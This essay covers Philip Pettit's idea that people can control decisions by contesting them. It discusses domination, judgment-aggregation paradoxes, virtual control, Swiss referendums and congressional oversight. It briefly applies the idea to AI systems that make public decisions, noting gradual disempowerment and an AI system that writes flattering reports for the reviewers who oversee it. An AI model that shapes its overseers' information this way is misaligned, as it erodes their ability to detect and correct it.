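# Contestability and editorial control: can the power to challenge decisions replace the power to make them?

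## What does it mean to control decisions that someone else makes?

In political theory, editorial control is control exercised by challenging, amending or rejecting decisions that others make. Its counterpart, authorial control, means making the decisions, either directly or through elected representatives. Both terms come from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known living defender of republicanism, a tradition of thought about freedom that runs from ancient Rome through the Italian city-states and seventeenth-century England to the American founders. It is unrelated to the American Republican Party. Pettit holds that a people can control its government without writing the laws, provided it has effective ways to contest what the government does. These include lawsuits, appeals, press campaigns, questions in parliament and street protests. Contestability is the degree to which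 the people affected by a decision can challenge it with a real prospect of changing it.

### Domination

Republicans care about control over government because of how they understand freedom, which they usually explain with the example of a slave who has a kindly master. In Persuasion's *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Pettit described the Roman version, in which the master is gentle and so gullible that the slave can get almost anything past him. The Romans still counted this slave unfree, because he does as he likes only while the master allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry adds a case in which the slave gets better at reading his master's moods and so suffers less interference every year. If freedom were just the absence of interference, we would oddly have to say that the slave becomes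 freer as he learns to stay on his master's good side.

Republican theorists call the wrong here domination, which means being subject to another agent's power to interfere in one's choices more or less at will, whether or not the agent uses it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government but, at election time, holds back and lets the worker talk. In Pettit's vocabulary, the worker has latitude but lacks liberty, because the employer remains in charge.

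Pettit cares most about security in the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts. He does not ask for total insulation from other people. People have enough security when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

Some critics doubt that domination is a separate evil. The encyclopedia traces the doubt back to William Paley, who suggested in 1785 that talk of this kind is an obscure way of talking about secure non-interference. On this reading, the worker wants a low chance of losing the job. More recently, the philosopher Niko Kolodny has accused republicans of worrying about mere possibilities. Pettit answers by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* this employer to fire the worker tomorrow, which means the employer has that power today. Or it may be possible *that* some employer will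 one day acquire such a power. Both possibilities are worrying in proportion to their likelihood, but only the existing power gives a further ground for complaint, which does not weaken as the employer becomes nicer.

It is hard to settle by argument whether that further reason matters much, and the definition probably won't persuade a reader who isn't troubled by the kindly master. But the two views lead to different remedies. Someone who wants only secure non-interference could be satisfied with a better master, while a republican wants the master to have less power.

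Governments constantly interfere with their citizens by taxing, forbidding and punishing. Even a lenient government can dominate. When the British parliament repealed the stamp tax on its American colonies in the 1760s, it also declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. If every power to interfere were dominating, no state could leave its citizens free, but interference need not dominate a person who controls it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her the keys that evening, he interferes with her, but on her terms, and he must answer to her for it. Pettit thinks citizens could stand to their state roughly as Andrea stands to Bob, though this depends heavily on what "control"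 means.

### Influence and control

Controlling a decision requires more than affecting it. Pettit argued in 2008 that a person influences a result if what she does makes a difference to it, but controls it only if she also pushes it in a direction that suits her. A thermostat that heated and cooled a room at random would affect the temperature without controlling it. A commentary on Pettit's theory from the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, gives the example of a man who stands in the road waving his arms. He influences the traffic because drivers brake and swerve, but he directs it only if they recognise his signals as having authority, as they would a police officer's.

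In politics, too, people can affect a decision without getting a result they want. Ten thousand angry letters may persuade a minister to postpone a plan, rename it, or push it through faster before the opposition can organise. But control does not have to be perfect. Pettit's definition of what it is for an agent to control for a goal requires general reliability and allows for failures. A thermostat still controls the heating even if it fails on the coldest night of the year. So a single lost appeal or famous victory is poor evidence of whether people control a decision-maker.

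### Authors and editors

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, Pettit (2002) compares citizens who contest decisions to the editors of a newspaper. Editors may write very little of what they print, but they reject pieces, demand changes, and negotiate over wording. Writers who know this adjust their drafts before submitting them. Editors also issue guidelines so that they have fewer problems to correct, much as a constitution rules out certain laws so that people don't have to contest each one. Editors share responsibility even for an article they print unchanged, because they could have stopped it. Pettit calls this virtual control.

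The comparison is part of Pettit's view that democracy should make government follow shared reasons, whereas many people think of democracy as the means by which a people imposes its collective will. Shared reasons are considerations that all sides accept as relevant to public decisions, even if they weigh them differently. A government can fail to follow them by overlooking a policy they support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or by adopting a policy that serves only a faction, which he calls a false positive. The people act as author through elections, which guard against false negatives because rival candidates compete to propose policies. They act as editor through contestation, which tests those proposals and guards against false positives, whether the faction is a majority looking after itself or a group of insiders with money and connections.

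A people that could only edit would therefore be well placed to stop a bad policy but would struggle to get a missing one adopted. Pettit qualifies this by pointing out that real editors often end up as co-authors, and that courts and inquiries likewise come to make proposals. He sees no harm in this mixing of roles, because everyone can still tell who the editor is.

A bigger mismatch in the comparison is that a newspaper editor can reject an article on her own authority, while a citizen who objects to a law can, on Pettit's own description, only trigger an impartial adjudication that somebody else decides. The citizen is more like an editor who has to take every rejection to an arbitrator, so the outcome depends heavily on the arbitrator.

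In his 2006 version of this argument, Pettit combined the contrast between author and editor with a second one, whether the people act as a single body or as many separate individuals. Three of the four resulting combinations make sense.

| | Authorial control | Editorial control |
|---|---|---|
| The people as one body | Voters elect a legislature, or settle a question by referendum | A popular assembly accepts or rejects what a senate proposes |
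| The people as many individuals | No workable case | A citizen challenges a decision in court or in the press |

The assembly in the upper right is an old idea. James Harrington, a seventeenth-century English republican, wanted a small senate to propose measures and a larger popular assembly to accept or reject them without drafting any itself. A referendum on whether to strike down an existing statute would be a modern equivalent.

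Filling the empty cell would require each citizen, individually, to be the author of the laws that bind her. Kolodny describes this as turning the state's commands into commands that you give yourself, and he thinks nobody can do it. Pettit agrees, because citizens will always disagree about what the state should command. If one resident wants the new prison north of the town and her neighbour wants it to the south, they cannot both be the author of the decision. Requiring everyone's consent would not fill the cell either, because it would give each resident a power to reject, which is editorial, and the town would probably never build anything. Individual editing avoids this problem because a thousand residents can each have the right to challenge the same site without agreeing on a better one.

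The top row has another problem, which is that if the people as a body can check the state, they might become a new master over each individual. Kolodny presses this objection, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Simpson. Pettit replies that the people are a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting, suing and protesting, and have no general capacity to form new ones. He argues that drivers who follow the rules of the road can collectively avoid collisions without having any collective power to attack cyclists. This reply works well if the constitution lists the people's powers narrowly, but it looks weaker if they can hold a binding referendum on any subject, including the rights of an unpopular minority.

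AI systems may come to make many of the decisions that people make now, from who gets a loan to how a ministry spends its budget. People would then no longer author those decisions, at least not one by one. If authorial control is the only kind there is, they would have lost control at that point, and the loss would be a case of gradual disempowerment, in which human influence over society fades step by step without anyone seizing power. If editorial control also counts, people could still control decisions they no longer make, so long as they could effectively challenge and reject them. Without that power, even people whom the system treated well would depend on the goodwill of whoever or whatever ran it, as they would under a kindly master.

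### Consultation, reasons, review and veto

"Having a say" can mean several things, some of which give people much more control than others. Suppose a ministry plans to build a prison at the edge of a town, a case close to one Pettit uses.

The ministry might consult the residents, asking for their views before it decides. It is then free to ignore them. It may also change the plan after reading what they wrote, but unless something makes its decision follow their objections, they have influence at most.

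The ministry might have to give reasons for its decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a democracy built on contestation requires legislatures, courts and agencies to present reasons and expose them to public debate, and an agency may not simply announce a result based on its expertise. Challengers can then test those reasons. If the ministry says that it chose the cheapest site, a resident can look up land prices. If she finds that the claim is false, she also needs somewhere to challenge the decision.

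A resident can contest a decision by asking a tribunal, court or ombudsman to review it. The encyclopedia also requires that such forums exist, that they are impartial, and that everyone has an equal opportunity to contest. The value of review depends on the reviewer's powers. Some reviewers can only recommend a change, while others can cancel the decision and send it back, or replace it with their own. In every case, the resident has to persuade a third party, who has the last word.

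The holder of a veto can block a decision without persuading anyone. In the Roman republic, the tribunes, who represented the common people, could block what the consuls wanted to do, so the consuls had to persuade them. If the town had a veto over the prison, the ministry would have to make the town an offer.

Vetoes have correspondingly large drawbacks. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) discusses ethnically divided societies, where each community may hold a veto to protect its vital interests, which can lead to deadlock. It proposes that a veto should have to pass a test of public reason, so that a community's own assessment of its vital interests would not be decisive. That seems sensible for divided societies, but if an outside body applies the test, the veto partly turns back into review. A veto also only preserves what is already there, so the town can use one to keep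 a prison out but not to get a school.

Pettit's standard for contestation is that people can challenge a decision by arguing, with some prospect of success, that shared reasons do not support it. This gives them more than consultation or a right to an explanation, but less than a personal veto, which would let any one resident block the town's decisions to extract concessions. The individual citizen gets a review that can change the decision, while vetoes belong to bodies that act for many people, such as the Roman tribunes or Harrington's assembly.

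## Why not have the people decide everything themselves?

The usual objection to people controlling public decisions by making them all themselves is that nobody has the time, since a ministry takes more decisions in a week than most citizens could study in a year. Pettit argues that even if everyone could vote on everything by phone and read up on it first, a large people still couldn't be the author of all public decisions, because its answers would often contradict one another.

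### A budget that doesn't add up

In Pettit's example, three voters must decide whether to raise taxes, whether to spend more on defence and whether to spend more on everything else. All three want a balanced budget, so if taxes stay the same, one kind of spending can rise only if the other falls.

| | Raise taxes? | Raise defence spending? | Raise other spending? | Does the budget balance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
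| Voter A | No | Yes | No, cut it | Yes |
| Voter B | No | No, cut it | Yes | Yes |
| Voter C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose each of three voters, A, B and C, has a preferred budget that balances. A and B outvote C on taxes, A and C outvote B on defence, and B and C outvote A on other spending. Together, these votes increase defence and other spending but reject the taxes needed to pay for them. None of the three voters wants that combination, and all would agree that the budget should balance. Better information wouldn't help, because nobody has made a mistake.

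Pettit and the political theorist Christian List showed that the trouble goes well beyond budgets. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no systematic procedure can always turn the consistent views of individuals into consistent views for the group. Dietrich and List (2009), in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, list the conditions that later work on the problem uses. In plain words, they are:

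- The procedure works for any combination of consistent views that the members happen to hold.
- It gives the group a consistent set of answers that covers every question.
- If all the members hold exactly the same views, the group adopts them.
- No single member dictates the group's answers.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question.

Each of these five requirements seems reasonable for a fair vote, but no procedure can meet them all when the questions are closely enough linked. A group that votes only on unrelated questions avoids this problem, but few governments are in that position because most of their decisions draw on the same budget.

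### Holding a majority to its reasons

Inconsistency matters for editorial control because it makes decisions harder to contest. Suppose the three votes leave no money for a clinic, and its patients want to challenge its closure. If a minister had closed it, they could remind her that she promised to spend more on health, and ask her to find the money or explain what had changed. They can't argue this way with the electorate, because nobody holds the combination of views that closed the clinic. A and B can explain why taxes shouldn't rise, and A and C can explain why the army needs more. Pettit concludes that people can challenge a decision by argument only if they can hold its maker to reasons. Government by constant referendum would therefore weaken editorial control, even though it looks like the most democratic arrangement.

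This counts against referendums only if elected bodies do better, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. If we replace the three voters with three parties of equal size, a parliament that votes item by item will produce the same budget. Courts have the problem too, and legal scholars noticed it there first, so a panel that hears challenges can be as inconsistent as the body it reviews. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. One finds that there was a valid contract and a breach, another that there was a breach but no valid contract, and the third that there was a valid contract but no breach. A majority thinks there was a valid contract and a majority thinks there was a breach, yet two of the three judges find for the defendant.

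Elected bodies do better when they have the right organisation. A cabinet can draft the budget as a whole, party discipline can get it passed, and a finance minister has to defend the total. Without a stable majority, much of this advantage disappears, and a government may borrow to cover promises that don't fit together. Pettit therefore needs to contrast organised with unorganised decision-makers, and some legislatures are unorganised.

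The people might also try to repair their own inconsistencies by voting on some questions first and letting the budget rule settle the rest. If the three voters start with taxes and defence, other spending has to fall, which B and C oppose. If they start with defence and other spending, taxes have to rise, which A and B oppose. If they start with taxes and other spending, defence has to be cut, which A and C oppose. The budget balances in every case, but whoever chooses the order of the votes also chooses which majority loses.

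Voting on whole budgets has a different problem. If A, B and C each vote for their own budget, every budget gets one vote, so they need run-offs. Suppose A's second choice is B's budget, B's second choice is C's, and C's second choice is A's. Then A's budget beats B's by two votes to one, and B's beats C's and C's beats A's by the same margin. Again, whoever arranges the run-offs has a lot of power over the result.

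*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that the inconsistency disappears if, roughly, the voters can be lined up so that on every question those in favour stand on one side and those against on the other. Majority voting then follows the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three voters can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. A long public debate might bring a real electorate closer to this pattern, for example if everyone came to see the budget as a choice between a larger and a smaller state, but it might also reveal new disagreements.

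Pettit therefore has a good case against settling every linked question by a separate popular vote. The case against an occasional referendum is much weaker, particularly if the question is self-contained or the ballot offers costed packages. But someone has to draft the packages and decide what goes to a vote, and that person already fills much of an author's role.

### Control without a collective will

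Pettit distinguishes three ways the people might control a government even if they can't make all its decisions themselves. The first is causal influence, in which what people do and think affects what the government does. This is too weak, as the earlier example of the man waving his arms in the road shows. The second is intentional direction, in which the people form a will and the government carries it out. Most people probably mean this when they speak of the will of the people, but the example of the three voters shows how often there may be no coherent will to carry out. Pettit prefers the third, institutional control, in which elections, rights of challenge and constitutional limits let the people keep the government's decisions in line with shared reasons without having to agree on what each decision should be.

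He compares this with a block of flats where an elected committee hires the cleaners, replaces the boiler and sets the service charge. The owners never vote on the boiler, but they expect the committee to justify its choice by cost, safety or reliability, which every owner accepts as relevant. If the committee gives the contract to the chair's brother at twice the going rate, any owner can object, and the committee can't defend itself by pointing out that it won the election. This gives the owners real control over the committee, even though they may never have agreed on a boiler.

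The comparison makes the idea easy to grasp, but it presents the state as a little better than it is. An owner who keeps losing the argument can sell and leave, and a court outside the building can overrule the committee. A citizen may be able to leave her state, but only for another one, and her state's own courts hear her complaints against it.

Institutional control also raises the question of whether people need to vote at all. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) describes what he calls a surprising consequence of Pettit's theory. Suppose that web searches and social media posts revealed everyone's political preferences as accurately as an election does, that a fair process turned those preferences into policy, and that the people stood ready to resist a government that ignored the results. Simpson thinks that this would meet Pettit's conditions for popular control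 without any elections. Popular control would then depend mostly on the people's readiness to resist, because a government that merely chose to follow the data would be another kindly master.

### Could the people become the master?

Simpson's main objection, which Kolodny draws on, is also about the people's readiness to resist. Simpson argues that a people able to check the state could dominate each citizen.

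Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master can restrain the slave alone, but any two can together. In one version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind, so the slave does what he likes only as long as both of them keep refusing to help. In the other, all three are kind. Simpson thinks the masters dominate the slave here too. Two of them would now have to change their minds instead of one, but the slave still has reason to stay on good terms with them all.

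A second, more realistic example is a young Dalit, a member of the group that the Indian caste system treats as untouchable, who draws water from a well that the upper castes also use. He is strong, carries a knife and could fight off one attacker. But if an angry Brahmin looks for someone to join him in an attack, the Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders. If all the villagers sincerely gave up caste prejudice, he would be much safer. Yet only their beliefs would have changed, and Pettit's theory doesn't allow the goodwill of the powerful to make anyone free.

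A republican might reply that the villagers have no joint power until they join forces. Simpson answers that the people would then have no power over the state either, because a revolution also requires them to join forces, and most of the time they haven't done so. If people who could join forces already have joint power, every citizen lives among groups that could overpower her, but if they don't, nothing stops the state from dominating everyone. Simpson concludes that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense, and that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue.

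Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett replied in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019). They accept most of Simpson's premises but deny that every group that might act together is already able to. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours would succeed if they attacked her together, and two of them may want to. But they can't act on the wish unless each knows that the other shares it and both know of a way to go about it. Sounding out a neighbour about an assault is also risky in a reasonably healthy society. So the pair might become able to attack her, but they aren't able to now.

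Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, make the same point with a small game. Two people can stop a third from doing something, but only if both join in. Each person who joins loses *c*, and each gains *v* if they succeed. If both join, each comes out ahead by *v* − *c* whenever *v* is greater than *c*. But if one expects the other to stay out, he would lose *c* by joining and gain nothing, so he stays out as well. The game therefore has one equilibrium in which they act together whenever both want to enough, and another in which neither ever acts, even if *v* is a hundred times *c*. Ingham and Lovett say that in the second equilibrium the pair has no real ability to interfere, however strongly both might come to want to.

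Lovett and Pettit argue that the people's power over government passes this test if citizens know that others will back them when they protest against an abuse, and if civic groups and memories of earlier protests show them how. The same habits make it hard to organise an attack on an individual, because others would condemn anyone who tried. Simpson replied in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

### Life-savers and councillors

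In his latest statement of the reply, Pettit distinguishes between two kinds of group. A local council is a corporate body that makes plans. If it wants to keep the public safe, it can assess any new danger and work out what to do. The life-savers it hires for the beach have a few plans ready, such as one for a swimmer caught in a current and one for a swimmer with cramp, and they carry out whichever fits. He likens the people to the life-savers because they too have a short list of ready-made plans, and none of them is for picking on a particular citizen.

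Kolodny answers that if the people protect a citizen by checking the state, they could also harm her by lifting the check and letting the state act against her. Pettit calls this a bad argument because people who have a joint plan for checking the state need not have one for ceasing to check it. Similarly, the drivers in his example have no joint plan for abandoning the rules of the road.

That doesn't fully answer the worry, because the check can disappear without anyone planning to remove it. This would happen if enough people each decided that the treatment of some unpopular group was none of their business. Pettit can still say that the state, not the people, would then dominate the group, but that wouldn't make its members any safer.

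The distinction between making and following plans is also less decisive than it seems. Pettit grants that the life-savers would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. So whether the people dominate anyone depends largely on which plans they have. If they have very few, they may be helpless against an abuse that nobody foresaw. Lovett and Pettit say that a working democracy won't have routine arrangements for resisting a government that goes rogue, so citizens would have to improvise from what they remember of earlier protests. But if the people can improvise against a government, they might also improvise against a minority. Pettit treats this as a power that the people might acquire but don't yet have, though the difference is slight for a minority with many enemies.

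The reply defeats Simpson's claim that nobody can ever be free in the republican sense, because strangers in a café who have never thought of throwing you out are not your masters. The reply works less well for people whom many others already dislike. Lovett and Pettit concede the case of a Black customer in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where every white customer knows that the others will help to eject him. They say that government can prevent such situations by making it harder for people to gang up, but a government controlled by those same customers may choose not to. The jogger's neighbours are also deterred partly by the disapproval they expect from everyone else. This disapproval is an outside check on any two neighbours, but for the town as a whole it comes close to the civic virtue that Simpson said freedom needs.

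The two halves of Pettit's case support each other. To author all its decisions consistently, a people would have to become more like the council, able to form judgments and make plans about anything. It could then make plans against any of its members, which would make Simpson's objection much harder to answer. Limiting the people to a short list of powers avoids that problem, but an unpopular citizen must then rely on others to use those powers for her, unless she can use some of them alone, such as the power to sue.

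## How can a power that is rarely used be control?

Most of the powers on that list go unused most of the time. Few citizens ever sue their government, and most laws pass without protest. Pettit needs these powers to count as control even when nobody is using them, just as an editor shares control over an article she prints unchanged.

### Standing ready to step in

Virtual control works like a driving lesson in a car with two brake pedals. The learner drives while the instructor watches the road. She has a rough idea of what she will accept, and she brakes only if he goes beyond it, for example by heading for a parked car. She may not touch the pedal once during a good lesson, but she is in control throughout because she would keep the car out of trouble if he drove badly. If she were asleep, or if someone had disconnected her pedal, the lesson could go just as well, but only because he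 happened to drive well.

Pettit worked the idea out in the 1990s to solve a puzzle about economics. Economists often explain behaviour by self-interest, yet people mostly return calls, help friends and vote without thinking about what they stand to gain. His answer, restated in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit, 2000), is that self-interest can be present in the background. People follow habit and custom until they see signs that a decision may seriously harm their interests. Then they weigh the consequences for themselves and usually do what suits them better.

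Pettit compares a rarely used power to posts on either side of a ball rolling in a straight line. Even if the ball never touches the posts, they explain why it would have stayed on course if something had knocked it sideways, though not why it started rolling or why it is still on course. He calls the posts standby causes and calls what they explain resilience.

People can have some control over a government through their powers to sue, protest and vote it out, even if they rarely use them. These powers may not be why a government behaves well, but they matter because people could use them if it began to behave badly. Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that even a ruling committee that always followed shared reasons would dominate the people it governs unless they could make it hard for the committee to do anything else.

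Officials can anticipate a challenge and change their decisions to avoid it. A learner driver who knows the instructor also has a brake slows down early, and a minister who expects an outcry over a bill may drop the worst clause before publishing it. Political scientists call this the rule of anticipated reactions, a name Carl Friedrich gave it in the 1930s. The unused power is then a cause of what happens, not just a backup. This strengthens the claim that people are in control, but it also makes their control hard to observe, since the public never sees the dropped clause.

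Sometimes it is better for the controller not to make the decisions herself. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit gives the example of electoral commissions. Politicians have an interest in how electoral boundaries are drawn, so parliament leaves the job to a commission and keeps only what he calls hands-off control. The commission has to justify its decisions by strict guidelines that all parties have accepted, and it can expect trouble if it fails to do so.

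### Scandal, outrage, reform

Pettit takes an example from the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who argued in 1958 that much of the growth of Victorian government followed a pattern in which somebody exposed an evil, the public found it intolerable, and ministers had to legislate. In a well-known case, a royal commission published a report in 1842, with drawings, on the women and small children who hauled coal underground. Within months, parliament had banned women, girls and boys under ten from working there. Most adults had no vote at the time, so they weren't the law's authors, even indirectly.

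On this reading, the Victorian public was a standby power. In most years it ignored mines and emigrant ships, but it could turn on a government when a scandal broke. That seems right but incomplete. Children had worked underground for generations before the report came out, and the public's readiness to be outraged did not help them while few people outside the coalfields knew about it.

Public outrage also fades. In MacDonagh's account, the first law against an abuse usually achieved little, and things improved only after the government appointed inspectors, who saw what was still going wrong and pressed for stricter laws. The scandals worked partly because they led to the appointment of officials who kept investigating after the public lost interest.

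### When is the threat of a challenge enough?

A small model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when the prospect of a challenge will restrain an official. Suppose he gains *g* from an abuse if it stands. If someone gets it reversed, he loses that gain and also pays a penalty *k*, such as a reprimand or a missed promotion. Let *p* be the chance of a reversal. To get *p*, we multiply the chance that someone notices the abuse by the chance that they then challenge it and the chance that the challenge succeeds. On average, the abuse is worth

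(1 − *p*)*g* − *pk*

to the official. This is negative, so that the abuse doesn't pay, only if *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *k*).

If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 4, the threshold is 0.2. If people notice 80% of abuses, challenge half of those and win 70% of their challenges, *p* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28. This is above the threshold, so an official who knows these odds will not commit the abuse. If people challenge only one in ten of the abuses they notice, *p* falls to 0.056 and he gains on average by committing the abuse, even though the law and the courts have not changed. Deterring him would then require a penalty about seventeen times the gain.

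Suppose there is no penalty, so *k* is zero. This is common in practice, because a court may simply cancel a decision and send it back without penalizing whoever made it. The threshold is then 1, so only certain reversal will deter the official, because at worst he ends up where he started.

The model also shows why counting reversals is misleading. When *p* is 0.28, officials commit no abuses, so there is nothing to reverse. When *p* is 0.056, they commit an abuse whenever they get the chance, and people reverse about one in eighteen. An outsider who saw only the successful appeals might conclude that the second system was healthier.

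The model leaves a lot out. The threat of reversal can make officials more careful, but it can't deter honest mistakes the way it deters abuses, because nobody weighs the gains from a mistake in advance. Officials also have to guess at *p*, and one famous case may frighten them more than the odds justify.

An unused power to challenge decisions can give control to the wrong people, because the threat of a challenge can also deter good decisions. If a rich landowner could delay a sensible planning decision in court for years, the official may drop it, and the landowner will have got his way without filing anything.

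### Why does nobody object?

When people leave a veto or a right of challenge unused, there are at least five possible explanations.

| Why nobody challenges | Is it control? | How one might tell |
|---|---|---|
| People are content | Only if they could have challenged effectively | See what happens when a decision displeases them |
| The decision-maker has anticipated their objections | Yes | Look for drafts that officials changed or dropped |
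| People don't know about the decision, or that they can challenge it | No | Inform some of them and see whether they object |
| They can't afford to challenge | No | Make challenges cheaper and see whether more arrive |
| The decision-maker has shaped what they see | No | Ask people who have an independent source of information |

Contentment alone doesn't show that people have control, since the slave of a kindly master may also be content. But contented people can still have control if they have a working power that they see no reason to use, like an instructor who doesn't need to step in because the student is doing well.

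Pettit's case is strongest when challenges are rare because officials anticipate objections, but it matters whose objections they anticipate. A tax office might be careful with companies that employ lawyers and careless with everyone else. Few in either group would appeal, but the low rate of appeals would reflect control for the companies and something close to domination for the rest.

The last explanation is the hardest to detect because it looks like the first. People who have seen only a flattering account of a decision will say in a survey that they are satisfied with it. This is especially worrying if an AI system knows more than its reviewers and also writes the reports they rely on.

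A good first step is to have someone independent check a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged. If the sample is full of errors, people probably don't know, lack the means to object or have been misled. If it has few errors, people may be content, or officials may have anticipated their objections. Telling these two apart would require finding out how officials would behave if people could no longer challenge them. A low rate of appeals isn't enough to settle the matter, because it fits all five explanations.

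### The Swiss referendum

Switzerland has long had a veto that people seldom use. It added the referendum to its constitution in 1874, and *The way to modern direct democracy in Switzerland*, from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, describes it as a control instrument for parliamentary laws. According to Social Report's *Initiated referenda*, opponents of a new federal law can force a popular vote, called an optional referendum, by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days of the law's publication. They can't use it to propose a law of their own, so the power is purely editorial.

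Swiss political scientists usually estimate that opponents force a vote on well under a tenth of the laws they could challenge. The Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Politics* (2024) counts 209 optional referendums up to March 2024, in which voters rejected 42% of the laws. These figures imply that voters have struck down fewer than one in twenty of the laws open to challenge. Voters would probably have rejected a smaller share of the unchallenged laws, because opponents pick the laws they think they can beat.

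Citizens who want to write the rules themselves do much worse. A popular initiative lets them put their own constitutional amendment to a vote, but in the same figures only 11% of 231 initiatives passed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an initiative also needs a majority in most of the cantons, the states that make up the Swiss federation. Still, the Swiss have found it much easier to block their parliament's decisions than to pass their own amendments.

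The veto may have had its largest effect on laws that never went to a vote. From 1848 the Radicals, a liberal party, held every seat in the Swiss government. After 1874 the Catholic conservatives, who couldn't outvote them in parliament, helped defeat one Radical law after another by referendum. In December 1891 voters rejected the government's plan to buy a railway company, and the responsible minister resigned. Parliament gave his seat to Josef Zemp, a Catholic conservative.

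The political scientist Leonhard Neidhart argued in 1970 that the referendum had turned Swiss lawmaking into a long negotiation. Governments learned to consult the parties, cantons and interest groups that might oppose a draft and bargain with them until a challenge became unlikely. If he is right, potential opponents exercised most of their control before parliament passed anything. It is hard to be sure, because a country with several languages, two main religions and strong cantons might have favoured compromise anyway.

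Neidhart's account also suggests that influence over drafts goes to whoever can credibly threaten a referendum. A trade union or a farmers' association can collect 50,000 signatures, but a scattered group with little money probably can't. Swissinfo reported that in 2015 campaigners failed to collect enough signatures against a decision on compensation payments between richer and poorer cantons. An outsider can't easily tell whether such a campaign failed because few people objected or because it had too few helpers.

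The threat that voters will reject a law has at least stayed credible. According to Le News' *Swiss votes initiatives and referenda a guide* (2025), Switzerland held roughly one federal vote a year between 1848 and 1900 and close to ten a year since 1991. These totals include initiatives and compulsory votes on constitutional changes, so they don't show that drafters have become worse at anticipating objections. But such frequent voting gives drafters reason to take the possibility of rejection seriously.

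### Inspections and complaints

Political scientists in the United States have long faced a similar puzzle, because Congress gives federal agencies large powers and then seems to do little to oversee them. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that critics were looking for the wrong kind of oversight. In what they called police-patrol oversight, Congress routinely inspects agencies' work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to complain and steps in when they do.

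They thought that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms because its members then waste no time on agencies that are causing no trouble and get the credit for helping people who are upset. A quiet Congress is therefore not necessarily negligent. *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* recounts that Morris Ogul had already written in 1976 of "latent" influence where critics saw an inactive Congress, and latent influence is virtual control under another name.

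MacDonald and McGrath (2016) cite several studies showing that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, so Congress patrols more than its reputation suggests. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) nevertheless describes Congress as tending to favour alarms. It repeats Morris Fiorina's explanation that members get little electoral reward for routine oversight, whereas alarms make headlines.

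It is also unclear how reliably legislators respond when someone raises an alarm. Hall and Miler (2008) pointed out that scholars knew much more about the procedures for controlling agencies than about when individual legislators choose to intervene. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore, 2023) summarises research which found that partisan and policy motives help drive congressional investigations. If so, legislators will probably pursue a complaint that embarrasses the other party's president more readily than an equally strong complaint that does not.

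In the model, a system of complaints works only if people notice an abuse and challenge it. Inspection can work without either, so it also protects the people least able to complain. Suppose an auditor checked 30% of decisions at random and got 70% of the abuses in them reversed. That would raise *p* to 0.21, just enough to deter the official, even if no one complained.

But inspectors usually answer to the government and look for what it tells them to. If people had no way to complain, they would still depend on a conscientious master, even if the inspectors were excellent. A republican therefore has reason to want both inspections, to find abuses that nobody reports, and complaints, to raise problems that the inspectors have ignored.

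Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a dispute over how much control Congress keeps when it delegates power to agencies. Some scholars think that delegating power amounts to giving it up, while others think that oversight is enough to prevent this. The dispute is hard to resolve because Congress would rarely punish either an agency that anticipated all its wishes or one that had escaped its notice.

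One way round the problem is to see what an agency does when its controllers change their minds. Barry Weingast and Mark Moran tried this in 1983 with the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers. They argued that the commission had been following Congress all along. It had pursued ambitious cases while the senators who oversaw it wanted them, and it got into trouble when less activist senators took their places. Many observers had concluded instead that Congress, which turned against the commission at the end of the 1970s, was finally taking control of an agency that had been acting on its own. Terry Moe objected in 1987 that Weingast and Moran had neglected other influences on the commission, including the president, who appoints its leaders.

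Even without Moe's objection, an agency that liked to please senators would pass this test. Showing control would require cases in which the agency disagreed with the senators but did what they wanted.

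## What must a right to challenge include to count as control?

A right to challenge restrains officials only if it would work when used, and many would not. A company that prints a complaints address on its bills gives customers a way to object, but it may never open their letters. Over more than twenty years, Pettit has set out what else people need before their objections amount to control.

### Shared reasons and open decisions

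Pettit's first precondition is that citizens and officials share a stock of reasons they can argue from. Residents who object that a new road will flood their street are appealing to a shared reason, whereas a man who says that God promised him the land is doing so only if everyone else believes it too.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit says that even a divided society acquires shared reasons through argument. People who disagree about the minimum wage have to offer each other considerations both sides think relevant, such as fairness or efficiency, or the argument will turn into a fight. These considerations gradually become community standards, which rule out countless policies that nobody would now think of proposing. The standards can also get stricter, as the American idea of equality did when it came to exclude "separate but equal" facilities for Black and white people.

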